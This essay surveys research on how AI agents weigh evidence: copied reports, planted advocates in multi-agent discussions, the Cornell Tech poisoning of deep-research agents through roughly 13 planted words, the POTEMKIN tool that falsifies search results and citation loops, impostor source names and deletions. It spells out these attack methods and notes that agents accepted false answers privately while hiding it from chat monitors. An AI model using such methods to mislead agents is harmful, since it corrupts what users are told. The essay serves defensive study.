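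*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) uses a similar example to distinguish the number of reports from the number of *evidence roots*, the original observations or documents behind them. The distinction matters more with AI agents because a system can produce another report with almost no effort. It can also do so by accident, for example by sending one document to several agents or passing one agent's summary to the next.

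### Reports that add nothing

Bara calls a new report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports an agent already holds:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the unknown fact, Z is the new report and R is the set of reports the agent already has. The left side measures how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who knows R. If it is zero, Z has a likelihood ratio of 1 given R.

Unlike an ordinary Sybil, an epistemic Sybil can come from an honest stranger, and it doesn't have to resemble any earlier report. For example, a faithful French translation of an article is an epistemic Sybil for an agent that has read the original, but an agent that hasn't read it can still learn from the translation.

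Repetition can't create evidence. Suppose E is a document and Y is any set of reports that agents produced from that document alone. Then:

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

When many agents' reports about a fact all come from one document, the reports together can't contain more information about the fact than the document does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory. If the document has a 70% chance of being right and a thousand agents repeat it perfectly, they are either all right or all wrong, and the chance that they are right is still 70%.

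A second report from the same document can still be useful. The first agent may have misread a table or missed a footnote, and a second reading can recover some of that information. But all the reports together can't provide more evidence than the document contains.

### Two identical reports

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and two agents, each right 70% of the time, both answer yes. The first answer moves the odds of yes from 1 to 7/3, a probability of 0.70. If the second agent copied the first, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.70. If it worked independently, its answer multiplies the odds by another 7/3 to 49/9, a probability of about 0.845.

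The two answers look the same in both cases. A rule that uses only their content must give the same probability in both, so it is wrong in at least one. Its best choice is the midpoint, 0.772, which is off by 0.072 either way. Any other number is further off in one of the cases, and choosing at random doesn't reduce the average error. This holds even if the rule is also given each agent's reliability.

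An agent that knows how often others copy can adjust its belief to account for copying. If half of all second answers are copies, two agents both answer yes with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.595 when the correct answer is yes, and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.195 when it is no. The agent should then believe yes with probability 0.595/0.79, or about 0.75. This is correct on average, but too high when the second answer was copied and too low when it was independent. An adversary can also exploit this adjustment by copying more than usual on the one question it cares about.

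### What repeated readings are worth

Most cases lie between a perfect copy and an independent report. Suppose several agents read the same document and each estimates a number, such as a company's revenue. Each estimate contains the document's error, which all the agents share, and the agent's own reading error. The document's error has variance D, and each reading error has variance M.

Averaging n estimates reduces the reading errors but leaves the document's error untouched:

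error variance with one document = D + M/n

If m agents each read a different document, and the documents' errors are independent, both kinds of error average out:

error variance with m documents = (D + M)/m

Setting the two equal shows how many independent reports the n estimates are worth. With r = D/(D + M), which is the correlation between the errors of two estimates from the same document, the result is:

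m = n ÷ (1 + r(n − 1))

If r is 0, the n reports count as n independent reports, and if r is 1, they count as one. For values in between, the number of independent reports they are worth approaches 1/r as n grows. Bara measured an r of 0.33 in the experiment described below. At that value, 32 reports are worth about 2.85 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total much above 3.

This still assumes that the agents misread the document independently, which is unlikely if they run on the same language model. If c is the correlation between their reading errors, the overall correlation is higher:

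r = (D + cM) ÷ (D + M)

The measured c was 0.72, which raises r to about 0.81. The table shows what the reports are worth with and without this correction.

| Reports from one document | Independent reading errors (r = 0.33) | Shared reading errors (r = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| Upper limit | 3.03 | 1.23 |

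The formula is exact only if the errors follow a bell curve and every pair of reports is equally correlated. For yes-or-no reports, it slightly overstates how many independent reports they are worth. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates that three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable and with a correlation of 0.3, are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

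### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Each call gave the model a short memo about a fictional company's quarterly revenue. The memo stated one segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to work out the total. The memo was usually off by about 50 from a true figure of around 500.

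A program then combined the estimates into an interval that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. When the program treated the estimates as independent, the interval contained the true figure for 94.0% of 300 companies with one reading of the memo, 40.0% with 16 readings and 26.3% with 32. Each new reading narrowed the interval but didn't make the estimate much more accurate.

When the program used the discount with r = 0.33, coverage stayed between 85% and 94%. When it also corrected for shared reading errors, coverage was between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of readings. Bara decided to test this second correction only after the first had fallen short, but estimated it from 100 separate companies.

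Another test used 16 reports throughout and varied the number of memos. With a single memo, the program that assumed independence covered the truth 40.0% of the time, while the one that used the discount covered it 86.0% of the time. When every report had its own memo, both covered it 92.7% of the time. Having many reports therefore does no harm if each has its own source.

The experiment used one small model, one kind of document and invented data, so the measured correlations may not hold elsewhere. A second reading helped only because the model was unreliable at arithmetic. A stronger model that always added correctly would produce exact copies, so 32 of its reports would provide no more evidence than one.

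### Similar wording and common ancestry

A system might try to remove repeated reports by discarding those that look alike. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports by how similar their text was, using sets of four reports that came from either one memo or four. Bara replaced the model's written explanations with stock text in either similar or varied vocabulary. Varying the vocabulary increased the average number of groups by 1.43, while using four memos instead of one increased it by only 0.04. At every setting, the filter either merged at least about 85% of the pairs from different memos or separated at least about 85% of the pairs from the same memo.

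The stock text contained no trace of the memo, so a filter that read only that text was bound to fail. The test shows that someone can completely hide that reports share a source, but not how often ordinary wording misleads a filter.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they checked were wire stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. Their software, which compared sequences of five words, recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites they generated with three language models.

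A second test looked for names, dates and numbers that were missing from the earlier article. A rewrite usually keeps the original details, while a reporter who did separate work tends to add new ones. The test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. It caught 74% when the rewriting model also invented details. But it caught only 17% of the real articles that shared a source, probably because journalists add their own material to a press release or wire story.

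Metales and colleagues also measured how much copies influence language models judging whether a claim is true. The table shows how often four older models accepted lies about invented people.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

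The label had no significant effect on the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. A single unlabelled report persuaded the model 64% of the time, but three labelled copies never did. The model also rejected true claims that carried the label.

Showing the model only one article from each group of copies worked better than adding a label. In a test with claims inserted into about 15,000 real articles, phi4 had accepted between 57% and 67% of lies, and this method cut that to 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

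Counting the groups without a model to judge them was much less effective. One rule accepted any claim that appeared in at least two groups. The software missed 8% of copies, so an attacker who sent ten had a 57% chance that at least one would pass as a separate source. Sending more would have raised that chance. The rule also rejected half of the true claims because only one source had reported them.

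None of these methods helps if two outlets agree to publish the same lie and write it up separately, because there are no copies to remove.

### Telling a model to count each source once

Another remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on current models. Each problem contained six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, and stated exactly how reliable and correlated they were. Without extra instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always gave almost exactly the right probability.

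The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol always complied, and where this made a difference, it made their answers less accurate. Accuracy fell most when reports from the same source had independent errors and each deserved full weight. On those problems, the instruction raised the models' average squared error by 0.044, about a third of the error that even a perfect reasoner would make.

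Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports, so the instruction helped it when the reports were effectively copies and hurt it by about the same amount when their errors were independent. A gentler note warning against counting too much or too little did almost no harm but helped Haiku much less.

Real agents seldom know how correlated the reports they receive are. When given exact figures for dependence, Opus and Sol matched the right answer in every case. When a follow-up test replaced those figures with a verbal description, Opus matched it in 32% of cases and Sol in 44%.

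Models also differ in whether they consider that several reports may share one source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. The variation changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol relied instead on the sources' past accuracy, and switched sides whenever the researchers swapped the two accuracy records.

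### Planted advocates in a discussion

Agents that discuss a question can also mistake repetition for evidence. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a chat room for 16 rounds to discuss a factual question, such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. All ten ran on the same language model. In some discussions, one or three of them had instructions to keep asserting a particular false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each ordinary agent for its answer.

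Across six models and three sets of questions, an average of 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer when there were no planted advocates. The average rose to 44.8% with one advocate and 60.5% with three. The advocates offered no new observations, so their later messages should have had almost no effect.

With three advocates, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When they still gave the true answer privately, they openly rejected the false one only 61.9% of the time. A monitor that read only the chat would therefore have badly underestimated how often agents accepted the false answer.

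The private answers might have summarized the discussion instead of giving the agents' own views. To check this, the researchers returned to the saved conversations and explicitly asked each agent for its own view. The share of false answers fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%.

Ordinary agents passed the error on. An agent's chance of switching to the false answer in a given round was 9% if none of its ordinary peers had switched, and 66% if at least five had. Part of this difference may be because agents are easier to mislead on some questions than on others. But the agents that had switched had no evidence of their own, much like the traders who raised their bids because other misled traders had.

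Adding more honest agents hardly helped. On the same questions, 39.3% of honest agents in a group of ten with one advocate ended with the false answer, compared with 45.6% when a single agent faced the advocate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowledge of the subject did not reliably protect models either. Two models could each answer 85% of one set of questions correctly, but with three advocates, GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 80% of its correct answers and HY3 only 25%.

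Nobody had warned these agents about false claims or asked them to check anything, so the results describe discussions without defences. The study also did not include the strongest current models, so it provides little evidence about them. Huang and colleagues suggest monitoring private answers and acting within the first few rounds, when most of the damage happens, but they didn't test a defence.

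One possible defence, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, is to test whether each agent would have voted differently without its peers' messages. The system gives less weight to votes that would have changed, and so estimates how many independent votes a consensus represents. This would identify agents that followed the group, but not agents that reached the same wrong answer separately.

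### Buyers who watch earlier buyers

Even perfectly rational agents can repeat very little evidence. *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades*, by Poojary and Berry, models buyers who arrive one at a time and decide whether to buy an item that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each buyer sees every earlier buyer's decision and receives a private hint that is right with probability p.

Suppose p is 0.7 and the first two buyers buy. The third can infer that both had favourable hints, which together outweigh its own, so it buys whatever its hint is, and nobody can infer its hint from its purchase. The fourth buyer and everyone after it are in the same position, which is called an information cascade. A thousand purchases may rest on two hints, and every purchase after the second is an epistemic Sybil. A bad item has a 15.5% chance of setting off such a run of purchases.

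Now suppose a share ε of the buyers are fakes who always appear to buy. Genuine buyers know this share but can't tell who is fake. They should count each refusal as 1, because fakes never refuse, and each purchase as:

w = log[(p + (1 − p)ε) ÷ (1 − p + pε)] ÷ log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

With p = 0.7 and 20% fakes, a purchase counts about 0.65 times as much as a refusal (w ≈ 0.65). Everyone starts buying once w times the number of purchases, minus the number of refusals, exceeds 1, and everyone starts refusing once this difference falls below −1.

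More fakes can make the outcome they promote less likely. When their share reaches 31.4%, w falls to 0.5, and it takes three purchases in a row, rather than two, to exceed the threshold. The table shows the effect for p = 0.7, calculated from Poojary and Berry's formulas. A good item is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and both cost 0.5.

| Share of fakes | Chance that everyone buys a good item | Chance that everyone buys a bad item | Average gain of a late buyer |
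|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.172 |
| Almost none | 75.1% | 13.8% | 0.153 |
| Just below 31.4% | 85.2% | 36.5% | 0.122 |
| Just above 31.4% | 76.5% | 21.5% | 0.138 |

In this example, a few more fakes around the threshold reduce the chance that everyone buys a bad item from 36.5% to 21.5%. Genuine buyers benefit from the extra fakes, though they would be better off with none. The sudden jumps probably depend on the model's simplifying assumption that every buyer has an equally reliable hint. The protection also depends on buyers knowing the share of fakes, because buyers who assumed there were none would give every fake purchase the same weight as a genuine one.

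Poojary and Berry compared ways a platform can help buyers when some purchase records are fake. Altering suspicious records generally worked best when fakes were rare, and removing them worked best when fakes were common. In some intermediate ranges, adding more fake purchases worked best because it pushed the share of fakes past the next threshold. They also cite research in which the first few buyers see only their own hints, which helps later buyers but disadvantages the early ones. Secret voting, as in Johnson's protocol, has a similar effect among AI agents.

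### What provenance can certify

An agent can't tell from reports alone whether they are copies, so it needs each report's *provenance*, a record of where the report came from and what its author derived it from. If a trusted system logs that an agent received only one document and summarised it, another agent that has read the document can give the summary almost no weight. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) recommends also recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. In that study, agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their answers.

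A log of documents is incomplete because a language model also uses information from its training. An agent asked only to paraphrase an article may correct a mistake in it, adding information that the article did not contain. Bara used fictional companies to rule this out. Even when provenance shows that eight reports came from one document, an agent still has to estimate r to know whether to count them as one report or two.

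If independent reports get more weight, an agent outside a trusted system has a reason to hide that it copied. A claim about sources takes little effort to make when nobody can check it, yet *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence even when nothing confirmed the claim.

An adversary could also discredit independent reports of a true story by falsely describing them as copies. In the experiments by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that three differently worded reports supported. When a note described the reports as rewrites of one story, the model accepted only 36%, although it had no way to check the note. By contrast, a note falsely describing three identical copies as independent didn't significantly increase acceptance by any of the four models.

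Digital signatures can prove who published a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher did its own research or that the document is true. An attacker with ten websites can publish the same fabricated claim on each and sign every copy, creating ten authentic evidence roots. Preventing this requires restricting who can create a root or setting a minimum cost for creating one.

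Full disclosure isn't always possible either. A journalist may need to show that two reports have different sources without naming the sources. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs might allow this, but leaves the method to future work, along with the question of how to make honest disclosure worthwhile.

Even complete and truthful records can't show that two sources err independently. Two surveys may miss the same group of people, two sensors may suffer the same interference, and two documents may rely on the same unrecorded conversation. The agents' own model can also cause shared errors. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) analyses agents that all see a problem through the same internal representation. Unless that representation fully determines the right answer, their error rate can't fall below a certain level, however many agents join, and nothing in their answers can distinguish a correct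 consensus from a wrong one. That limit doesn't cover a different kind of agent, so a second opinion from a different model may be more useful than another thirty from the same one.

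## Posts planted for research agents and later deleted

A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. In July 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, described an experiment in which researchers at Cornell Tech added as few as 13 words to a page that such agents were likely to read. The agents then recommended things that don't exist, including BananaCoin, a cryptocurrency, and SilverPath, a dating app for divorced men over 50. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, said the method worked 20% to 40% of the time and cost two cents a run.

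On a real forum, a moderator might delete such a post within days, or the attacker might delete it once it had served its purpose. By then the agent may have stored what it read. The agent therefore has to decide how much to believe a post while it is up, and what to do with that belief after the post is deleted.

### One page for many questions

The attack works because agents often retrieve the same pages for different questions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. Many of these pages came up again however the question was worded. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different questions comparing products.

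The researchers then simulated the attack:

1. For each agent and topic, they picked the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often.
2. A language model wrote a passage promoting an invented product and shortened it to about 13 words.
3. Whenever the agent's own search returned the chosen page, their software added these words to the short extract shown in the search results. Nothing on the live web changed.
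4. They counted the reports that named the product.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | All runs that named the product | Named the product after retrieving the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Triedman's 20% to 40% matches the share of all runs. The paper's summary gives 38% to 51%, which counts only runs that retrieved the altered page. No report named the product unless the agent had retrieved that page, so the attacker mainly has to choose a page that agents will find.

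Agents that read whole Reddit threads were also vulnerable. The researchers put a passage of about 130 words at the end of three threads per topic, where it made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved. The agents still named the product in 18% to 31% of all runs.

The results also varied by subject. Agents that retrieved the altered page named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. After moderators of a supplements forum reported real attacks of this kind, the researchers asked one agent 460 questions about supplements, and it named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

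All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be harder to fool. The researchers didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have meant planting fakes on the live web, but they did count how often two of them cited user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so commercial agents probably differ a great deal in how exposed they are to planted posts.

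### Filtering out planted text

An agent can block the attack by ignoring every site with user-written content. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue, plausibly, that such scores barely reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. A blocklist would also miss any small forums that aren't on it.

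More selective filters did badly. A common one discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because some attacks use garbled strings. These fakes were more fluent than genuine posts, so the filter would have thrown out the genuine posts first. Checking the finished report for oddities also failed. A report that named the fake product was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

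The agent could also use a language model to check each user-written extract for signs of manipulation. The researchers calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, but they didn't test how many fakes it would catch.

### False search results and invented papers

An attacker with more control can falsify much of what an agent sees. For *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built POTEMKIN, a program that sits between an agent and its search tools and changes what the tools return.

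In one test, agents used ten search results to judge whether a claim was true. Without an attack, five older models were wrong 7.9% of the time, not counting cases where they declined to answer. Their error rate rose to 40.2% when one of the ten results was false, 55.8% when three were, and 57.9% when five were. In this test, an attacker gained little by controlling more than three results.

False results written like plain news reports misled the models most often, at 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for a formal academic style and 36.9% for vague rumours, so an agent that distrusts only sloppy writing is easy to mislead.

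The models also rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8% when it was confident. An attacker could exploit this by restating a true claim more cautiously. But judging from the percentages, each model saw only about 15 true claims in each wording, and the increase came entirely from two of the five models.

In another test, agents had to review the research on a subject in at most ten steps. POTEMKIN added invented papers that cited one another in a loop, so an agent that followed the references kept returning to the same papers. GPT-4o entered the loop in 95% of runs. Llama 3 did so in only 6%, but mostly because it rarely followed references. It entered the loop in seven of the eight runs where it used the tools properly.

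The researchers repeated both tests on five newer models, though stronger ones have appeared since.

| Model | Wrong verdicts, five false results in ten | Runs that entered the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, down from 58.4% for the older models under the same attack. Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and resisting false references are separate skills. Qwen3.5's results fit that conclusion, but the two newer models that best resisted false content also entered the loop least often.

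Two simple defences stopped the loop completely and made false search results less effective, but agents using them completed fewer ordinary tasks. Telling agents to scrutinise what their tools returned cut the success rate of false results from 41% to 14% and task completion from 83% to 54%. A filter for improbable text cut the success rate to 22% and task completion to 48%. At its default setting, the filter flagged all the genuine material, so a flag was not evidence that something was fake.

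### Trusting a familiar name

An agent can also judge a claim by who published it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 language models had built-in preferences among sources (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*). They showed a model two versions of the same story under the names of different outlets and asked which met higher journalistic standards. The content was equivalent, so a consistent choice had to come from the outlet's name. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another.

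These preferences also affected choices among real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, one of each. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

A preference for certain sources protects an agent if those sources are more accurate and the name is genuine. The models' preferences varied by subject, and they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was about medicine but 19% when it was about computer vision. An agent with this habit would rightly trust a medical journal over an anonymous post about supplements.

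An impostor can exploit that trust. Suppose an outlet reports 45% of the true claims on some subject and 5% of the false ones, so its reports have a likelihood ratio of 9. A site with a nearly identical name then publishes another 20% of the false claims. If the agent can't tell the sites apart, the ratio drops to 0.45/0.25, or 1.8.

Khan and colleagues warn that such an attack is possible, though they didn't stage one. In their tests, models placed similar trust in names and web addresses that looked alike. GPT-4.1 Nano also made the reverse mistake of trusting a genuine source less under a different name. It preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its account name on X. Ordinary software can check an address against a list of genuine ones more reliably than a model can judge whether it looks right.

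That check wouldn't stop a planted comment, because the comment appears at a real forum's address. The agent has to base its trust on who wrote the passage, and on most forums the writer is a stranger.

### What a deletion reveals

Suppose people post a claim 50% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, and they later withdraw 10% of the true posts and 60% of the false ones. The table shows how confident an agent that starts at 50% should be in the claim.

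| What the agent observes | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new post | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 62.5% |
| The post still stands later | 0.45 | 0.12 | 3.75 | 79% |
| The post has been withdrawn | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 22% |
| The agent arrives late and finds nothing | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 38% |

After a withdrawal, the agent's belief in the claim should end up at 22%, well below the 50% it started at. An agent that erased the post from its memory would return to 50% and be too confident. The last row describes an agent that never saw the post and can't tell whether there was one, so it has weaker evidence against the claim than an agent that read the post and kept a record of it.

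These figures depend on why posts disappear. If a forum deletes everything after a month, planted and honest posts are equally likely to be deleted, so a deletion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the agent should stay at 62.5%. Cancelled orders are weak evidence of deceit for a similar reason, since honest traders cancel orders too.

A post's survival is weak evidence that it's accurate if nobody checks it. Zhang and colleagues cite a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade. They didn't test how long their own planted text would survive on a moderated forum.

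A post's weight can more than double, from 1.67 to 3.75, if it is still up after a waiting period, but waiting delays true news as much as false. An agent can wait a week when comparing kettles, but not when looking for reports of a product recall.

An adversary can exploit deletions too. A company could post a true complaint about its own product and then delete it, so that agents believe the complaint less than if they had never read it. It could also report other people's true complaints as abuse until moderators removed them. If 60% of true posts disappeared this way, and the same share of false posts did, agents could not use a deletion to judge whether a post was true. The reason for a deletion therefore matters. A moderator's note that a post came from a fake account is better evidence than an unexplained gap, and an author's own deletion is weak evidence because it takes almost no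 effort.

### People take back about half

Even when a retraction is clear, people tend not to undo the original belief completely. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) showed this in *Retractions*, using a box that holds one "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and four "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants see balls drawn from the box and put back, and estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow.

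A yellow draw has probability 3/5 if the truth ball is yellow and 2/5 if it is blue, a ratio of 1.5, so one yellow draw should raise the estimate that the truth ball is yellow from 50% to 60%. If the experimenters then reveal that this draw was a noise ball, the estimate should return to 50%, just as it should if a second draw were blue. The experimenters chose which draw to check at random, so the retraction only cancelled the draw. Forum moderators check posts because they look false, so a deletion can push belief below its starting point.

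The team recruited 1,212 people across several versions of the experiment. In the main version, a new draw moved estimates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and an equivalent retraction moved them by about half as much. Neither distrust of whoever issued the retraction nor attachment to a political view can explain the difference, because neither played any part. Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are harder to process because a retraction has meaning only in combination with the evidence it cancels. Participants took longer over retractions and made larger errors.

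Retractions worked better when they concerned the latest draw, perhaps because participants could return to their previous estimate. A computer program can keep all its previous estimates, so it needn't handle retractions of older evidence any worse.

Existing opinions also matter outside the laboratory. In *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (2023), people who saw that a social media post relied on a retracted paper changed their beliefs about unfamiliar topics, but on masks, the one familiar topic, their earlier beliefs strongly influenced their response. Gonçalves and colleagues report that seven of the ten most cited retracted papers in one database had each been cited more than a hundred times since their retraction. An agent that checks only the original paper could still pick up its claim from a paper that cites it.

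### Models often take back too much

Language models can make the opposite mistake. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. Every model chose correctly in this task. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority, but B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

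The models were right 93.1% of the time when the withdrawal changed the correct answer, but only 46.7% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same. Many models seem to have treated the loss of one reason for a conclusion as a reason against it. An agent that did this would abandon a well-supported conclusion because somebody deleted one of several posts that supported it.

| Task | Right when the answer should stay | Right when it should change |
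|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| The same, with brief written reasoning | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| Tracking events in a story (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% |

The story task shows that models don't always overreact. Models also varied widely. On the candidate task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer 17% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B kept it 91% of the time. None of the ten models had more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not carry over to the strongest current models.

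Reminding five of the models to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training them on examples of each task raised it by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. But training on the candidate task alone raised accuracy on the other three by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned the pattern of a task more than a general way to handle withdrawals.

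### What an agent has to store

An agent can avoid both mistakes by keeping a separate record of its evidence instead of relying on the model's impression of a conversation. Suppose it starts at even odds that a supplement works. It then reads a post with a likelihood ratio of 1.67 and an independent laboratory test with a ratio of 4, which raise the odds to 6.67 to 1, a probability of 87%. When the post disappears, the agent should replace 1.67 with 0.28 and keep the test's ratio. The new odds are 0.28 × 4, or about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 53%.

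An agent that had stored only the figure of 87% couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know that the post had contributed. And if the "laboratory test" turned out to be a summary of the same post, its ratio of 4 would have to go as well, leaving 22%. For each piece of evidence, the agent therefore needs to keep:

- the exact passage, its author and its address;
- when the author posted it and when the agent read it;
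- how much weight the agent gave it, and which other beliefs rest on it;
- when the agent last checked the source, and what it found.

The agent has to check that the passage is still there, not just that the page loads. In the Cornell attack, the planted words are a comment on a busy thread, which will still load after a moderator removes the comment. Search results aren't a reliable check either, because search engines take time to update and may still show deleted words. If a connection fails, the agent should try again before lowering its belief, because the failure doesn't mean the post was withdrawn.

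An agent can check the few sources behind a decision just before it acts, since checking every source constantly would be slow. It can check more sources if the decision is expensive or hard to reverse.

### Memory that outlives the page

When an agent rewrites the notes it keeps between sessions, it can drop their sources. *FORGE* (Pan et al., 2026) found that when a research agent repeatedly summarised its own findings, planted material moved from the framing of the report into its factual premises. A note that began as "one forum user recommends SilverPath" might end up as "SilverPath is a leading app for divorced men". The second version doesn't mention the forum, so an agent reading only that note would not know to check the forum again. Tying each step back to the user's original question lowered the attack's score from 38.5% to 18.3%, though on only ten questions.

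The benchmark *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice that a new observation invalidates an old memory, even one it doesn't mention, and whether they also revise the beliefs that depended on that memory. For example, if a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, a stored list of favourite restaurants near home is out of date too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a memory system for this problem. It stores each memory with its time, its source and links to the memories that depend on it. When new evidence replaces a memory, the system marks the old one as superseded and follows its links, without deleting anything. It flags claims that relied on the old memory as needing verification, and labels past decisions based on those claims as historical. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that recorded the reasons for each conclusion so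 they could withdraw it if a reason failed.

The researchers tested the system on 300 questions about 100 small sets of memories. The table compares how often it and two alternatives answered correctly.

| Memory system | All questions | Questions that assume an outdated fact | Questions about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Linked notes without validity marks | 90% | 71% | 100% |
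| A model rewrites old notes in place | 63% | 47% | 42% |

Overwriting notes did the most damage, because it destroyed the record of what used to be true. An agent that overwrites its notes also can't recognise that a post it once relied on has disappeared.

Most of PACMI's advantage came from a step that checks whether a question relies on outdated information. Without it, accuracy fell to 83%. Following the links mattered less: when the researchers switched that off, errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300, a difference that could be due to chance. Links may matter more in an agent with thousands of notes, since each set in this test held only six memories and the model usually received the new evidence anyway. PACMI also made 400 extra model calls over the whole test, compared with 100 for each of the other two systems.

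People had supplied the links between memories in advance, whereas a working agent would have to record them itself as it forms each belief. The test also contained no dependent memory that should have survived because it had independent support. Because of this gap, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, their results don't show whether the system would avoid the mistake that Park and colleagues found. An agent that marks a claim as needing verification can still look for other support, but one that marks a decision as historical without looking could discard a decision that was still sound.

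## Signals backed by a deposit or a stake

Someone who plants a false post on a forum and later deletes it loses nothing. If the forum held a $500 deposit from the poster and paid it to anyone who proved the post false, an agent could reasonably give the post more weight. The deposit meets Spence's condition for an informative signal because a liar risks losing it, while an honest poster gets it back.

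### The arithmetic of deposits

Suppose a sender gains G if others believe a false claim, and loses a deposit D with probability q. Lying pays when:

G > q × D

If a lie gains G = $200 and the liar forfeits a deposit of D = $500 when caught, a 30% chance of getting caught means an average loss of $150, which leaves the liar $50 ahead. At a 50% chance, the average loss is $250 and lying no longer pays. An agent therefore can't judge how much weight a claim deserves from the size of the deposit alone.

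The formula assumes that a liar keeps the $200 even when caught. If the liar also has to give it back, lying with a 30% chance of being caught brings in only $140 on average, which is less than the $150 it costs.

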